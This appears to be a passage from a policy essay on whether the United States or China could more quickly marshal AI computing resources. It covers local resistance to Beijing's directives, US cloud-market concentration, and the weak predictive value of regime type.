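Beijing does not always get its way either. Local officials can delay, reinterpret or quietly ignore an instruction that threatens jobs and tax revenue, even though, as Jernite and colleagues point out, local rules that contradict national law are invalid. In 2005 the central government issued a policy to restrain the steel industry's expansion. By 2013 China's steel output had more than doubled, partly because local governments protected their mills and helped them expand. Provinces would probably be glad to host AI data centers but less willing to give up chips or electricity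 to another province, as a single national cluster might require.

The American AI industry is in one respect easier to direct than China's, because fewer companies control it. Jernite and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 84 percent of the American cloud market in late 2024, while several sizable companies share China's. They argue that this concentration gives the US government unusual influence, because pressure on one or two providers can affect the whole industry. These companies are rich enough to resist, but a president would have only a few of them to deal with.

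### Can regime type predict this contest?

An average difference between two types of government is a poor predictor of which of two particular countries will move faster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that authoritarian states take an average of 18 months to finish a certain kind of project and democracies take 20, with a standard deviation of six months in each group. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen authoritarian state would finish before a randomly chosen democracy only 59 percent of the time. The real studies justify even less confidence, because none of them measures how quickly countries build large computing clusters.

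The United States and China are also unlike most countries in the data. The typical dictatorship of the past two centuries was poor and imported its technology, whereas China makes most of its own electrical equipment and has private companies that can train advanced models. The United States, unlike the typical democracy, can print the world's main reserve currency and pressure the foreign companies that supply advanced chips.

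Each country has also been fast at some things and slow at others under the same political system. China built railways quickly but has progressed slowly in advanced chips, and the Kennedy administration resumed underground nuclear testing much sooner than atmospheric testing.
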